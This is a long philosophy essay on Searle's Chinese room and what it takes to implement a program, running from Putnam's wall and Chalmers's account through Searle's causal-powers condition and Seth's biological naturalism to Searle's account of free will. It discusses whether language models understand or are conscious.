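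Rapaport (2017) rejects the premise even in its narrow sense and argues that syntax suffices for semantics. In his view, a system understands a word when it links the word to its concepts, which are also symbols inside the system. A large network of such links would rule out many readings that a single gate allows. But Rapaport would still have to show either that it rules out all but one reading, or that a system can understand a word without the word having a single meaning for it.

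### From the recipe to the cake

Another objection disputes the step from programs to the machines that run them, not the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The premises are as good as Searle's, but the conclusion is absurd, because following a recipe produces a crumbly cake even though the recipe itself isn't crumbly.

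Dennett makes the same point about programs. A program on a shelf can't even add two numbers, let alone understand anything, and nobody ever thought that it could. The question is what happens when a machine runs it. To program a machine, in Dennett's description, is to reorganise the way in which each of its states depends on earlier ones, and he thinks that this is just what could give something a mind. (He also thinks it unlikely, as a matter of fact, that anything except an organic brain could run the right programs.)

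Searle answers that the only power symbols have, as symbols, is to cause the next step of the program when the machine is running. The machine has other powers, such as giving off heat, but these come from its physical construction. A defender of strong AI can't appeal to them, because on that view the physical construction doesn't matter. Searle concludes that his opponents must either appeal to the program in the abstract, which has no causal powers, or appeal to the physics of the machine and abandon strong AI.

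The answer does expose a weakness in the parody. A recipe calls for flour, butter and eggs, and the cake is crumbly partly because of their physical properties. Someone who used sand instead would not be implementing the recipe. A program doesn't specify a material, so it can be implemented in water pipes as well as in silicon.

The dilemma leaves out a machine's causal organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, which lies between the abstract program and the machine's particular physics. This organisation is concrete, because a real machine either has it or lacks it, but it isn't tied to one material, because machines made of silicon and of water pipes can share it. When Searle says that a program can only cause its own next step, he describes one link in this pattern. Each neuron in a brain might also do little more than affect the next ones.

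Some achievements depend only on how a machine is organised. Any machine that implements a card-sorting program, with the cards as its input, will put them in order, whatever it is made of. Others, such as digestion, depend on materials. As Searle points out, nobody could digest a pizza by running a simulation of digestion. The third premise is about symbols, not organised machines, so we can't use it to decide whether understanding is more like sorting or digestion.

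### The wall that runs WordStar

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which program a machine is running. Searle had already cast doubt on this with his remark about his stomach and with an example in his 1984 lectures, where he said that a pen lying on a desk is, in a trivial sense, a digital computer whose program is "Stay there." He turned this idea into a new argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. He asserts that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that if the wall is big enough, it is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

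The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a detailed argument of this kind in 1988. In a small example, an automaton (an abstract machine) alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds it goes through A, B, A, B. During the same four seconds, a wall goes through four states, s1, s2, s3 and s4, each a different complete arrangement of its molecules. We define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".

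| Second | State of the wall | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

Under these definitions the wall has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has "run" the automaton. The trick works for any object that never returns to exactly the same state. Putnam thought this was true of ordinary objects because radiation and gravity from their surroundings are always affecting them. With longer definitions we could match the wall to a longer run of a more complicated automaton.

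If strong AI is true and running a program requires only a mapping from physical states to the program's states, every wall understands Chinese. Putnam concluded that computation can't be the foundation for a theory of mind. Alternatively, running a program may require more than such a mapping.

### What it takes to run a program

We defined A and B after seeing what the wall did. We can see what these definitions omit by giving the automaton an input. It changes state when it receives a 0 and stays in its current state when it receives a 1. During the four seconds, it received only 0s. For the wall, we count being left alone as a 0 and a knock as a 1.

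Suppose someone had knocked during the second second. The automaton would have stayed in B. The wall might still have gone into s3, which would be the wrong state because we defined s3 as A. Or the knock might have put the wall into a new arrangement of molecules that we hadn't defined as either A or B. The mapping matches only what actually happened, whereas a program specifies what would happen in every case it covers. A computer running WordStar would have displayed a different letter if the user had pressed a different key.

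Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, defines when a physical system implements an automaton. Let the automaton's rules have the form (I, S) → (S′, O), meaning that input I in state S leads to state S′ and output O. A physical system implements the automaton if we can map its states, inputs and outputs onto the automaton's so that, for every rule, receiving an input corresponding to I while in a state corresponding to S would reliably cause the system to enter a state corresponding to S′ and produce an output corresponding to O. This must hold even for rules that never come into play. Suppose a wall's molecules go from one state to the next as a rule requires, but a lorry passing in the street would have sent them somewhere else. Then the first state didn't lead to the second in the required sense, even on the run that we observed.

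Other critics of the wall argument propose similar conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block objects that Searle ignores counterfactuals, since whether a system runs a program depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. John Haugeland requires a causal process that reliably carries out the program's operations, and symbols that the system can write and later read back. A chance pattern of molecules in a wall meets neither requirement.

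Chalmers found that his own definition was still too permissive. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and a second automaton also always outputs 0, but only after a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime. If we add to the first device a dial with enough settings and a memory that records every input, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can then label each state with the one the prime-tester would have reached after the same history. All the required conditionals are true under this labeling, so the first device counts as implementing the prime-tester even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

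Chalmers responds by requiring states that have parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], and the rules say how each value depends on the earlier ones. To implement it, a system must have a separate physical region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. A system that simply records its inputs no longer counts as an implementation. To get around the requirement, a system would have to copy its whole previous state into every one of its parts at every step, so a system with three parts would become 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as large within a hundred steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

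On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, set out at length in *Physical Computation* (2015), a system that computes must also have a certain function. It must be a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule, where the rule depends on differences between the states and not on the material that carries them. The states need not mean anything. A laptop has such a function, unlike a wall. The account also explains how a machine can miscalculate, which happens when it fails to perform its function. Searle's wall can never miscalculate, because we can always adjust the mapping to fit whatever it does.

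Not everyone accepts these further conditions. In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer argues that a simple mapping is enough and concludes that implementation depends purely on an observer's ascription. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up Putnam's claim that ordinary objects implement whole automata, but argues that over a limited time each implements the *trace* of one, the series of states it goes through on a particular run. This matters if what happens in a mind at a given moment depends only on what is actually going on. Maudlin raised the same difficulty about consciousness. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a machine changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this would change the machine's present experience.

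The objection is much less troubling for understanding than for experience. A recording of a fluent Chinese speaker plays the right sounds in the right order, but it would play the same sounds if we asked different questions. That is a large part of why we don't credit the recording with understanding, since understanding a question is partly being able to deal with others like it.

### Whether computation is in the eye of the beholder

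Searle expected an answer of this kind. In the same address he allowed that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer. He thought this would not solve the deeper problem. Zeros, ones and symbols are not among the terms of physics. He argued that a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1, so syntax is observer-relative and nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer. Searle compared computers with chairs. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way.

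Rey objects that a property can be missing from physics without being observer-relative. Predators don't appear in physics either, but wolves hunted deer before anyone existed to describe them. Searle's comparison with chairs also implies that the underlying structure doesn't depend on an observer, since a chair has its shape whether or not anyone sits on it. He says we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text-editing program. He denies only that the pattern would be a computation without someone to interpret it as one.

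A defender of strong AI doesn't need to call the system "computational". On Chalmers's account, strong AI is the claim that a certain causal organisation is enough for a mind, and a system has or lacks this organisation regardless of what anyone calls it. Searle considers the suggestion that we drop talk of symbols and speak only of physical states and the transitions between them. He replies that such a state is computational only relative to an interpretation. This reply concerns how we classify the state, and doesn't give us a reason to think that the transitions or their effects depend on an observer.

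The observer does choose which automaton to mention, though, since, as Chalmers points out, most systems implement many at once. The gate computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage we call true, and it satisfies all the causal conditions under both descriptions. Shagrir argues that the problem can also arise for complex automata, because the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several different ones simultaneously. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this consequence for a powerful computer running two AI programs, where it seems harmless. The consequence is harder to accept if the two automata are two descriptions of the same activity, like the two readings of the gate.

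Preston takes a position between the two sides, holding that computers literally compute, but only because someone has assigned labels to their internal states, so computing is not intrinsic to the machine. This view fits the gate well, because the engineer who wires it into a circuit determines whether it serves as an "and" or an "or". Piccinini's account has a similar consequence for artefacts, since a laptop gets its function from the people who make and use it. On either view, people help determine what the machine computes, but they can't make a wall run WordStar just by deciding that it does.

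### Whether Searle's two arguments fit together

Searle presents the later argument as an addition to the Chinese room argument. He says he had already shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and has now shown that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He also says he was wrong to assume in the original argument that computers have a syntax.

The two arguments are consistent if, in the first, Searle grants only for the sake of argument that a computer has a syntax. He can then say that syntax wouldn't give the computer a mind, and that in any case it has a syntax only because we interpret it that way. The later argument reaches his conclusion in fewer steps and needs neither the room nor the third premise. Whether someone understands Chinese doesn't depend on an observer, so if running a program does, understanding Chinese can't consist in running a program. A reviewer in The New York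 Review of Books added that if a program needs a mind to interpret it, explaining minds by programs is circular. Both points depend on the claim that running a program is observer-relative, which is doubtful if running a program is a matter of causal organisation.

Searle can't use both arguments to describe the same machine. In 1984 he said that a computer has syntax but no semantics. On his later view, a computer has neither on its own and gets both from its users, who interpret its states as symbols and give the symbols meanings. It would have syntax without semantics only if its users treated its states as symbols but gave them no meanings. So on that view, the slogan that computers have only syntax doesn't describe what is inside them, which is many physical parts that affect one another. The third premise leaves open whether these parts could have states with content.

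The later view also weakens the comparison between the man in the room and a computer. Searle says that a person who works through a program follows its rules, because he is conscious of them and acts on them, while a computer only behaves as if it followed rules. On this view, the man, who recognises symbols by their shapes and looks up what to do with them, is doing something that no computer does. Searle had argued in 1984 that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no computer could understand it just by running the program, because a computer has nothing that the man lacks. If the two work so differently, Searle needs another reason to conclude from the man's lack of understanding that the computer doesn't understand either.

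### What a formal description leaves out

A criterion of understanding may refer to the program that a system is running, but only if the system runs it because of its causal organisation, not merely because someone has found a mapping. The wall fails this condition. The thermostat meets it because it would have turned the heat on if the room had been colder, so it implements a very small automaton in the full sense. The Chinese room also qualifies, since a different question would have led the man to follow different rules and give a different answer. So do the robot's computer and a computer running a language model. If we change one word of the text that the model receives, the numbers at later stages of its calculation change as the program specifies. But since even a thermostat meets the condition, understanding can't consist in implementing just any program, and a defender of strong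 AI has to say which programs matter and why.

As the gate example shows, even a complete formal account of what a system does and would do can leave open what its states are about. A criterion must therefore also specify what makes a state about hamburgers rather than chess. It could rely on facts that the formal description omits, such as what causes the state or how the system came to have it, or on an argument that a rich enough organisation allows only one interpretation. It can't rely on users' interpretations, because then the system would have only derived intentionality.

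The same considerations count against quickly dismissing the language model as only manipulating symbols. That description is true at one level, and it doesn't mention meaning. But a description of a dog's brain in terms of cells and chemicals doesn't mention meaning either, and people don't normally conclude from this that the dog isn't thinking about its dinner.

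## Searle's own condition, the causal powers of the brain

### Five propositions

If no program is enough for understanding, something else must explain why people understand their own languages. Searle gave his answer in the abstract of his 1980 paper, which sets out five propositions:

1. Causal features of the brain produce intentionality in human beings and animals.
2. Running a program is never enough, by itself, for intentionality.
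3. So the brain doesn't produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing a program. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

Searle regards the first proposition as an empirical fact, and the Chinese room is his argument for the second. The third follows from these two if it means that running a program can't be the *whole* explanation. A program might still be enough when combined with something else, such as the right connections to the world.

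Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says people are machines that think. An artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, he says, and Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. He denies only that anything could think *solely* because it ran the right program.

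Searle also accuses his opponents of dualism. He argues that if the same program can run on any material, and the program is all that matters, then the mind has no essential connection with the brain. He admits that this isn't Descartes's dualism of two substances, but he thinks it shares Descartes's assumption that what is mental about the mind is independent of the brain's physical properties. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because a process can be independent of any *particular* material and still need some material. Sorting cards, for example, doesn't depend on what a machine is made of, but nobody thinks that sorting is non-physical.

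### What "equal powers" could mean

Searle calls the fourth proposition a trivial consequence of the first. Whether he is right depends on what "equal" means. An aeroplane has a power equal to a bird's in the sense that both can get off the ground, though the aeroplane has no feathers. If "equal" is read this way, the fourth proposition means that whatever produces intentionality has the power to produce it. This is trivial, and it can't help us decide a new case, because we would have to find out whether a robot had intentionality before we could find out whether it had the required power.

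If "equal powers" meant particular features of the brain, such as the chemistry of its neurons, we could examine the robot for them. But on this reading the fourth proposition doesn't follow from the first. Brain processes may be sufficient for intentionality without being necessary, just as aspirin relieves headaches but so do drugs with a different chemistry. Searle himself rejects this reading when he allows that Martians might have intentionality with brains made of different material.

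The comparison with photosynthesis shows that Searle's condition lacks a test. A biologist could check whether an unfamiliar organism uses light to make sugar without knowing anything about its pigments. For intentionality, the obvious counterpart to sugar would be intelligent behaviour, but Searle holds that a system could behave exactly like a Chinese speaker and understand nothing. He calls the question about Martians empirical without saying which observations would answer it.

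Searle is also less open-minded about some materials than others. He writes that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff to have ...". The toilet paper comes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of it and a pile of small stones. If the question is empirical for Martian brains, it should be empirical for water pipes too. Searle may well be right about them, but his condition doesn't explain why.

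Some critics at Berkeley argued that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality requires, and that this will be artificial intelligence. Searle called this the many mansions reply. His only objection was that it trivialised the project by redefining AI as whatever artificially produces cognition. He had set out to refute strong AI, a definite claim that these critics no longer defend. His objection is fair, but it also applies to his own condition, which requires whatever produces intentionality without specifying what that is.

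### The simulated brain and the water pipes

Defenders of the brain simulator reply object that Schank's program worked with information about restaurants. They propose a program that instead simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we denied that this machine understood the story, they argue, we would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did.

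Searle first remarks that simulating the brain is an odd proposal for a believer in strong AI, since strong AI was supposed to let us understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaces the man's symbols with water pipes. Each connection in the plumbing corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who suggests that the two together do, he replies that the man could carry out all the firings in his imagination. In Searle's view, the simulation reproduces the formal structure of the firings, but not what matters about the brain, "its ability to produce intentional states".

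The water-pipe example relies on intuition more than the original room did. The man in the room took in questions and gave answers, as a reader of Chinese does, and it was striking that he understood none of them, but it is no surprise that a man turning taps doesn't understand Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the verdict now rests on the feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Having the man imagine the plumbing instead only repeats the step from the man to the system that Copeland disputed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that similar reasoning would show that brains don't understand either, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

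Searle says the pipes separate the brain's formal properties from its causal ones. But the pipes have a causal organisation too, so the example separates this organisation from the chemistry that normally implements it. Steven Pinker thinks the brain's relevant powers lie in the pattern of connections, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden says the biochemistry matters to psychology only because of the information-bearing functions it supports. Searle needs an argument against these views, and the pipes only illustrate his disagreement with them.

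The combination reply puts the simulated brain inside a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle thinks we could rationally ascribe intentionality to this robot until we knew more about it. He then supposes we discover that a man inside is matching meaningless symbols by rules, unaware that they come from the robot's camera or move its arms. He thinks we would then regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", because we could explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind.

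That can't be a sufficient reason. A complete physiology of the dog would explain its movements through nerves and muscles, and we wouldn't conclude that the dog had never wanted to go out. Searle's answer is that the dog's nerves have the right causal powers and the robot's computer lacks them. So the argument about the dummy depends on his condition and can't be used to support it.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

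In 1980, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described an awkward consequence of Searle's view. If surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that each responded to inputs exactly as the old cell did, you would go on talking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

Cole and Foelber explored similar cases in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links them to the Chinese room through the example of Otto, a patient with a disease that makes his neurons fail. When the first one fails, surgeons put a remotely controlled artificial neuron beside it. Whenever Otto's other neurons stimulate the device, a light comes on in the room, and Searle, who has never heard of Otto, follows a program that tells him which switches and valves to operate. The device then releases the chemicals that the healthy neuron would have released, so the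 rest of Otto's brain works as before. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more neurons, until he is running a simulation of the whole brain. Otto's friends notice no change. The question is at what point Otto stops understanding them.

It would be strange if whether Otto understands depended on one particular neuron. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, so he could say that Otto's fades. But halfway through, Otto still follows every story, gets the jokes and sincerely says that he has no trouble with the language. He doesn't hesitate or make mistakes, as a person whose French is fading does. If he has lost half his understanding, the loss affects nothing he says or does.

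David Chalmers uses replacement cases to argue about conscious experience. If Otto's experiences were fading, he would be badly wrong about them while reasoning perfectly well, which Chalmers finds implausible. In another version, someone switches control of a person back and forth between her brain and a silicon duplicate. If the duplicate had different experiences, her experiences would change dramatically with each switch, and she would not notice even while attending to them. Chalmers concludes that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

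The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this kind of argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), because he doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so that silicon replacements would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which makes it hard to separate their signals from their metabolism. If replacement would change how the brain works, and eventually how the person behaves, we needn't suppose that consciousness would survive it. Seth adds that we learn little about our own world by "just imagining" a replacement if there is good reason to think it impossible.

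Seth also presents the argument as though it relied on the inference that if replacing one cell is harmless, replacing them all is too. That would be as poor as inferring that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* replies that Chalmers explicitly rejects this reasoning. Chalmers accepts that experience might fade by degrees, and argues that the halfway cases are implausible in themselves.

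Cao's point about nitric oxide is good evidence that a silicon brain would be very hard to build, but it gives less support to Searle. If Otto lost his understanding because the devices failed to do something that neurons do, a functionalist could explain the loss by the change in organisation. Searle needs the chemistry to matter even when everything the neurons do for one another stays the same. This position is consistent, but it implies that someone could lose all understanding of English without anyone, including that person, being able to tell.

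The replacement argument wouldn't show that strong AI is true either. Otto keeps his body, his past and the organisation of a human brain down to the individual cells. At most, the argument shows that *this* organisation is enough in those circumstances, whatever physical parts carry it out. A language model shares neither the organisation nor the circumstances.

### From understanding to consciousness

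Searle later tied intentionality to consciousness. In 1990 he defended the connection principle, according to which an unconscious state can be intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. His argument begins with "aspectual shape", the particular way in which a state presents its object. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although water and H₂O are the same thing. Searle holds that only consciousness can make it a fact that a state has one aspectual shape and not another, and he concludes that an intentional state must have some connection with consciousness.

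This would solve the problem raised by the electronic gate, which computes "and" on one reading of its voltages and "or" on another. If Searle is right, my thought is about a hamburger rather than a chess move because of how it presents its object to me when I am conscious of the thought. The view also makes his condition more definite, since the brain's relevant power would include the power to produce consciousness.

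Ned Block objected that almost everything counts as accessible to consciousness "in principle". Searle had imagined people who want water but have a blockage that keeps the desire from ever becoming conscious. He still counted the desire as accessible in principle, apparently because these people are in the same brain state as people who consciously want water. Block considered English speakers who pronounce the "ng" in "finger" differently from the "ng" in "singer". They seem to follow an unconscious rule, because if you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer". Searle denied that such deeply unconscious rules were mental. But we can imagine people who consciously apply the rule and whose brains are then in the same state as those of ordinary speakers. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers would merely have a blockage, and their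 rule would also count as accessible in principle.

If Block is right, the principle rules out very few states of the human brain. It might still rule out the states of a computer because they don't resemble the brain state of anyone conscious. But that exclusion would depend on physical resemblance, and we would again have to ask which resemblances matter.

Block also distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". A state may be conscious in the sense that it is available for reasoning and speech, or in the sense that there is something it is like to be in it. In the first sense, two states could be alike in themselves and differ only in whether they are available to the mechanisms of speech, which seems a poor reason to call only one of them mental. In the second sense, Searle has to show that there is nothing it is like to be in the states he excludes. Block mentions a driver who arrives at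 the office with no memory of the journey. Perhaps there was something it was like to see each red light, although the driver can't report it. Searle replied that such a driver is still conscious of the road, only inattentively, and would otherwise have crashed. That is reasonable for human drivers, but cars now steer themselves, so avoiding a crash can't be what makes a state conscious.

The philosopher Terry Horgan sides with Searle. He thinks the real moral of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states with a felt character that is itself directed at something. Dennett thinks Searle has confused the claim that a system can't get meaning from syntax with the claim that it can't get *awareness* of meaning from syntax. A system might have states that are about hamburgers without being aware that they are.

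Searle had already tried to answer this charge in 1980. He wrote that the computer that prints "4" doesn't merely lack further information about what its symbols mean, because the symbols have no meaning for the computer. But Dennett's point still weakens the evidence from the room, since the man reports only that he isn't aware of any meaning. Searle needs something like the connection principle to conclude that there is no meaning for the man to be aware of.

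A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for that principle. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12". Your brain handled the question normally, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding consists in the experience, you misunderstood the question and gave the right answer by luck. But you would also get later sums right, so it seems at least as natural to say that you understood the question and had a peculiar experience.

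Animals also raise doubts about the principle. People credit dogs and toddlers with a little understanding of language, and it isn't clear that they are thereby claiming anything about what it is like to be a dog. Searle could reply that they take the dog's consciousness for granted, which is probably true of most dog owners. But that shows only that understanding and consciousness go together in the cases we know best.

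### Biological naturalism

Searle called his view biological naturalism. He held that brain processes cause conscious states, which are higher-level features of the brain. Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Unlike Searle in 1980, he proposes some features of living things that might explain why.

Living cells continually rebuild their own parts and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer produces outputs, but it does not make itself. Seth connects autopoiesis with a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the body's own condition, such as its blood pressure, and help to control it. Seth thinks that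 emotions and moods may depend on such predictions.

Seth joins the two ideas using the free energy principle, a mathematical theory about systems that keep themselves in existence. A cell's parts can be scattered in far more ways than they can form a living cell, so the cell must keep itself within a narrow range of states. It can't measure its own disorder directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, variational free energy, that depends on its sensory signals. Under certain assumptions, this quantity amounts to an error in predicting those signals. Seth therefore sees one process in both the metabolism of cells and conscious perception. If he is right, and he grants that he may be "wrong altogether", consciousness depends on living matter, and a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily made of carbon.

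Time may matter as well. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes Seth as saying that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, whereas living systems can't escape physical time. If time does matter, Maudlin's machine, which takes one step every thousand years, would lack something a brain has, even though it runs the right program.

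These proposals name possible causal powers, which Searle did not do. For any of these features to serve as a criterion, it would have to be necessary for consciousness and unique to living things. Leonard Dung sets out the argument in this form in his reply to Seth, and finds no good reason to think that consciousness requires any of the features. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* agrees, and quotes a similar objection from Matthias Michel, who points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast may also be good at minimising free energy. Our bodies go on regulating themselves while we are under anaesthetic, so self-maintenance can't be what distinguishes a conscious state from an unconscious one. It could still be a condition that every conscious creature has to meet, but Seth would need a separate argument for that.

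Even biologically minded philosophers disagree about which feature matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general view but rejects his emphasis on prediction. He argues that actions exist to get things done, and that prediction serves action rather than the reverse. A male funnel-web spider, for example, can spend years in his den ambushing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but no female will come to him, so he must eventually leave despite the risk. A coral that releases its eggs or sperm into the sea at the right moment never finds out whether it succeeded.

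The features also may not be unique to living things. Kleiner notes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that engineers already use the free energy principle to design AI systems, and that some experimental chips work with continuous, finely timed processes. If biological naturalists name a definite feature, engineers may soon build it into a machine that nobody would otherwise call alive. If they instead keep choosing whatever machines still lack, their choice reflects only what engineers have not yet built.

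As a way out, Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description, computational or otherwise, captures what conscious organisms have in common. On this definition, the formal specification a machine is built to could not be what makes it conscious. But the definition gives up on a general criterion, because it rules out using formal descriptions to pick out conscious systems and offers no other way to do so.

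Seth offers a more promising suggestion, describing ways to measure whether a system's large-scale activity can be predicted without knowing the details underneath. In a working computer it can, because engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the electronics. If the brain's activity can also be predicted this way, its chemistry probably matters only as a means of producing that activity, and if it can't, the details affect what the brain does. Neither result would show by itself what produces consciousness or understanding, but we could use such measurements to learn which of the brain's causal powers we would have to reproduce to get the same activity.

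### The condition applied

Searle says the thermostat "is not a candidate" for real beliefs. Almost everyone who thinks belief requires consciousness or life will agree. But he never says which causal power the thermostat lacks, so his condition adds nothing to his original judgement that it has no beliefs.

The condition works best for the dog, because it explains why a dog's bodily similarity to us is evidence of intentionality. A dog's brain is made of the same kinds of cells as ours and evolved from the same ancestral brains, so if our brains produce intentionality, a dog's probably does too. We can infer this without knowing which features of the brain are responsible. The inference becomes weaker as the physical similarity decreases, and it gives little guidance about a Martian.

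The Chinese room contains a complete human brain, so in one sense the whole system has all the causal powers that Searle requires. He recognises that the man is made of the right material, and says that running the program adds nothing to the intentionality he already has. So the powers have to help produce the particular understanding, not just be present in the system, and Searle's condition doesn't specify when they do. The man's brain plainly isn't giving *him* an understanding of Chinese, but to deny that the system understands it, Searle has to rely on his arguments about syntax.

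Searle denies that the robot has any intentional states, because only its wiring and program make it move. Seth grants that a robot that had to maintain its energy supply and repair its structure would regulate itself in a real, though non-biological, way, but he thinks it still wouldn't produce itself as a cell does. Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees, arguing in his reply to Seth that a robot could be autopoietic, or self-producing.

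A language model runs on ordinary chips, and it neither regulates a body nor rebuilds itself. On Seth's view, this counts against its being conscious. If it can't be conscious, and Searle is right that intentional states must be at least potentially conscious, then it understands nothing, however well it answers. Both steps are open to dispute, and Seth doesn't take the second, from lacking consciousness to lacking understanding. He treats consciousness and intelligence as different things, and allows that a good enough simulation of some kinds of intelligence may be real intelligence. He also mentions in a footnote that language models may need a body and an environment for genuine understanding, whether or not they are conscious. This condition would differ from Searle's because it concerns how a system is connected to the world rather than what it is made of.

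## Searle's gap between reasons, decisions and actions

### Three gaps in one choice

In *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Searle (2006) holds that people ordinarily don't experience their reasons as forcing their decisions. Suppose a diner prefers veal to pork, but the pork is cheaper. These reasons don't seem to force her choice, so there is a gap between her reasons and her decision. Once she has settled on the veal, she still has to tell the waiter, and her decision doesn't seem to force her to do so. This is a second gap, between the decision and the start of the action. A third appears in actions that take time, such as learning German or swimming the English Channel, because a swimmer who has set off still has to keep going.

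Searle regards the three gaps as parts of one continuous experience, in which no conscious state seems to compel the next. Perception mostly lacks this gap. Someone who looks at a tree in a park can't decide what to see, though she can choose to see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. In his Palermo lecture *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle (2010) says that people in the grip of an addiction, an obsession or a compulsion don't experience the gap either.

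Searle uses the example of ordering in a restaurant to argue that we can't act without assuming that we are free. A determinist, who believes that prior causes fix everything that happens, can't avoid choosing by telling the waiter that she will wait and see what she orders, because she could make sense of that refusal only as her own free choice. Searle grants that this isn't evidence that free will exists. In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will*, a reply to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Searle (2007) adds that a scientist could assume her own freedom while doing the research that refuted it, without contradicting herself, just as someone who studies colour vision might rely on colours in the laboratory and conclude that they are an illusion.

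The example may show less than Searle thinks. A determinist has a good reason not to wait and see, because her own deliberation is one of the causes of what she orders. She has to assume that thinking about the menu will make a difference and that she doesn't yet know what she will choose, but both assumptions are compatible with determinism.

### Where the gap lies

Searle's gap lies between earlier and later stages of deciding and acting. In *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?*, a review of *Rationality in Action*, Freeman locates it between the total state of the brain at one time and its total state at a later time. Searle's gap is separate from what philosophers call the "explanatory gap", which is the difficulty of explaining why a process in the brain should feel like anything.

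Searle denies that there is any gap between neurons and consciousness at a single moment. He explains why in "Free Will as a Problem in Neurobiology" (2001; later the first chapter of *Freedom and Neurobiology*, and published in Turkish as *Nörobiyolojide Bir Problem Olarak Özgür İrade*, 2020), using the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's example of a wheel rolling down a hill. The wheel consists entirely of molecules, and their behaviour makes it solid. Its solidity affects the path each molecule takes, but it is only a condition the molecules are in, not something added to them. Searle thinks consciousness is related to neurons in much the same way, so that the state of the neurons at any moment fixes the conscious state.

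The open question is whether the state of the brain at one moment fixes its state at the next. On this view, free will, if it exists, happens over time. Searle's question for neurobiology is whether the brain also lacks causally sufficient conditions when people experience the gap. Causally sufficient conditions are prior conditions that together leave only one possible outcome.

### Explaining an action by its reasons

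Searle also finds the gap in the way we explain actions. He compares three explanations:

1. I punched a hole in the ballot paper because I wanted to vote for Bush.
2. I had a bad headache because I wanted to vote for Bush.
3. The glass broke because I accidentally knocked it off the table.

The sentences about the ballot and the headache have the same grammar, but Searle groups the headache with the glass because in both cases one thing caused another and, in the circumstances, the effect had to follow. The explanation of the vote doesn't imply that the voter had to vote as he did, yet it seems complete because he knows why he did it. Searle assumes that an adequate causal explanation must cite conditions that were sufficient in the context, so he concludes that reasons don't explain actions in the ordinary causal way. They explain why a *self* acted as it did. By a self he roughly means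 conscious agency combined with conscious rationality, not an extra entity inside the brain.

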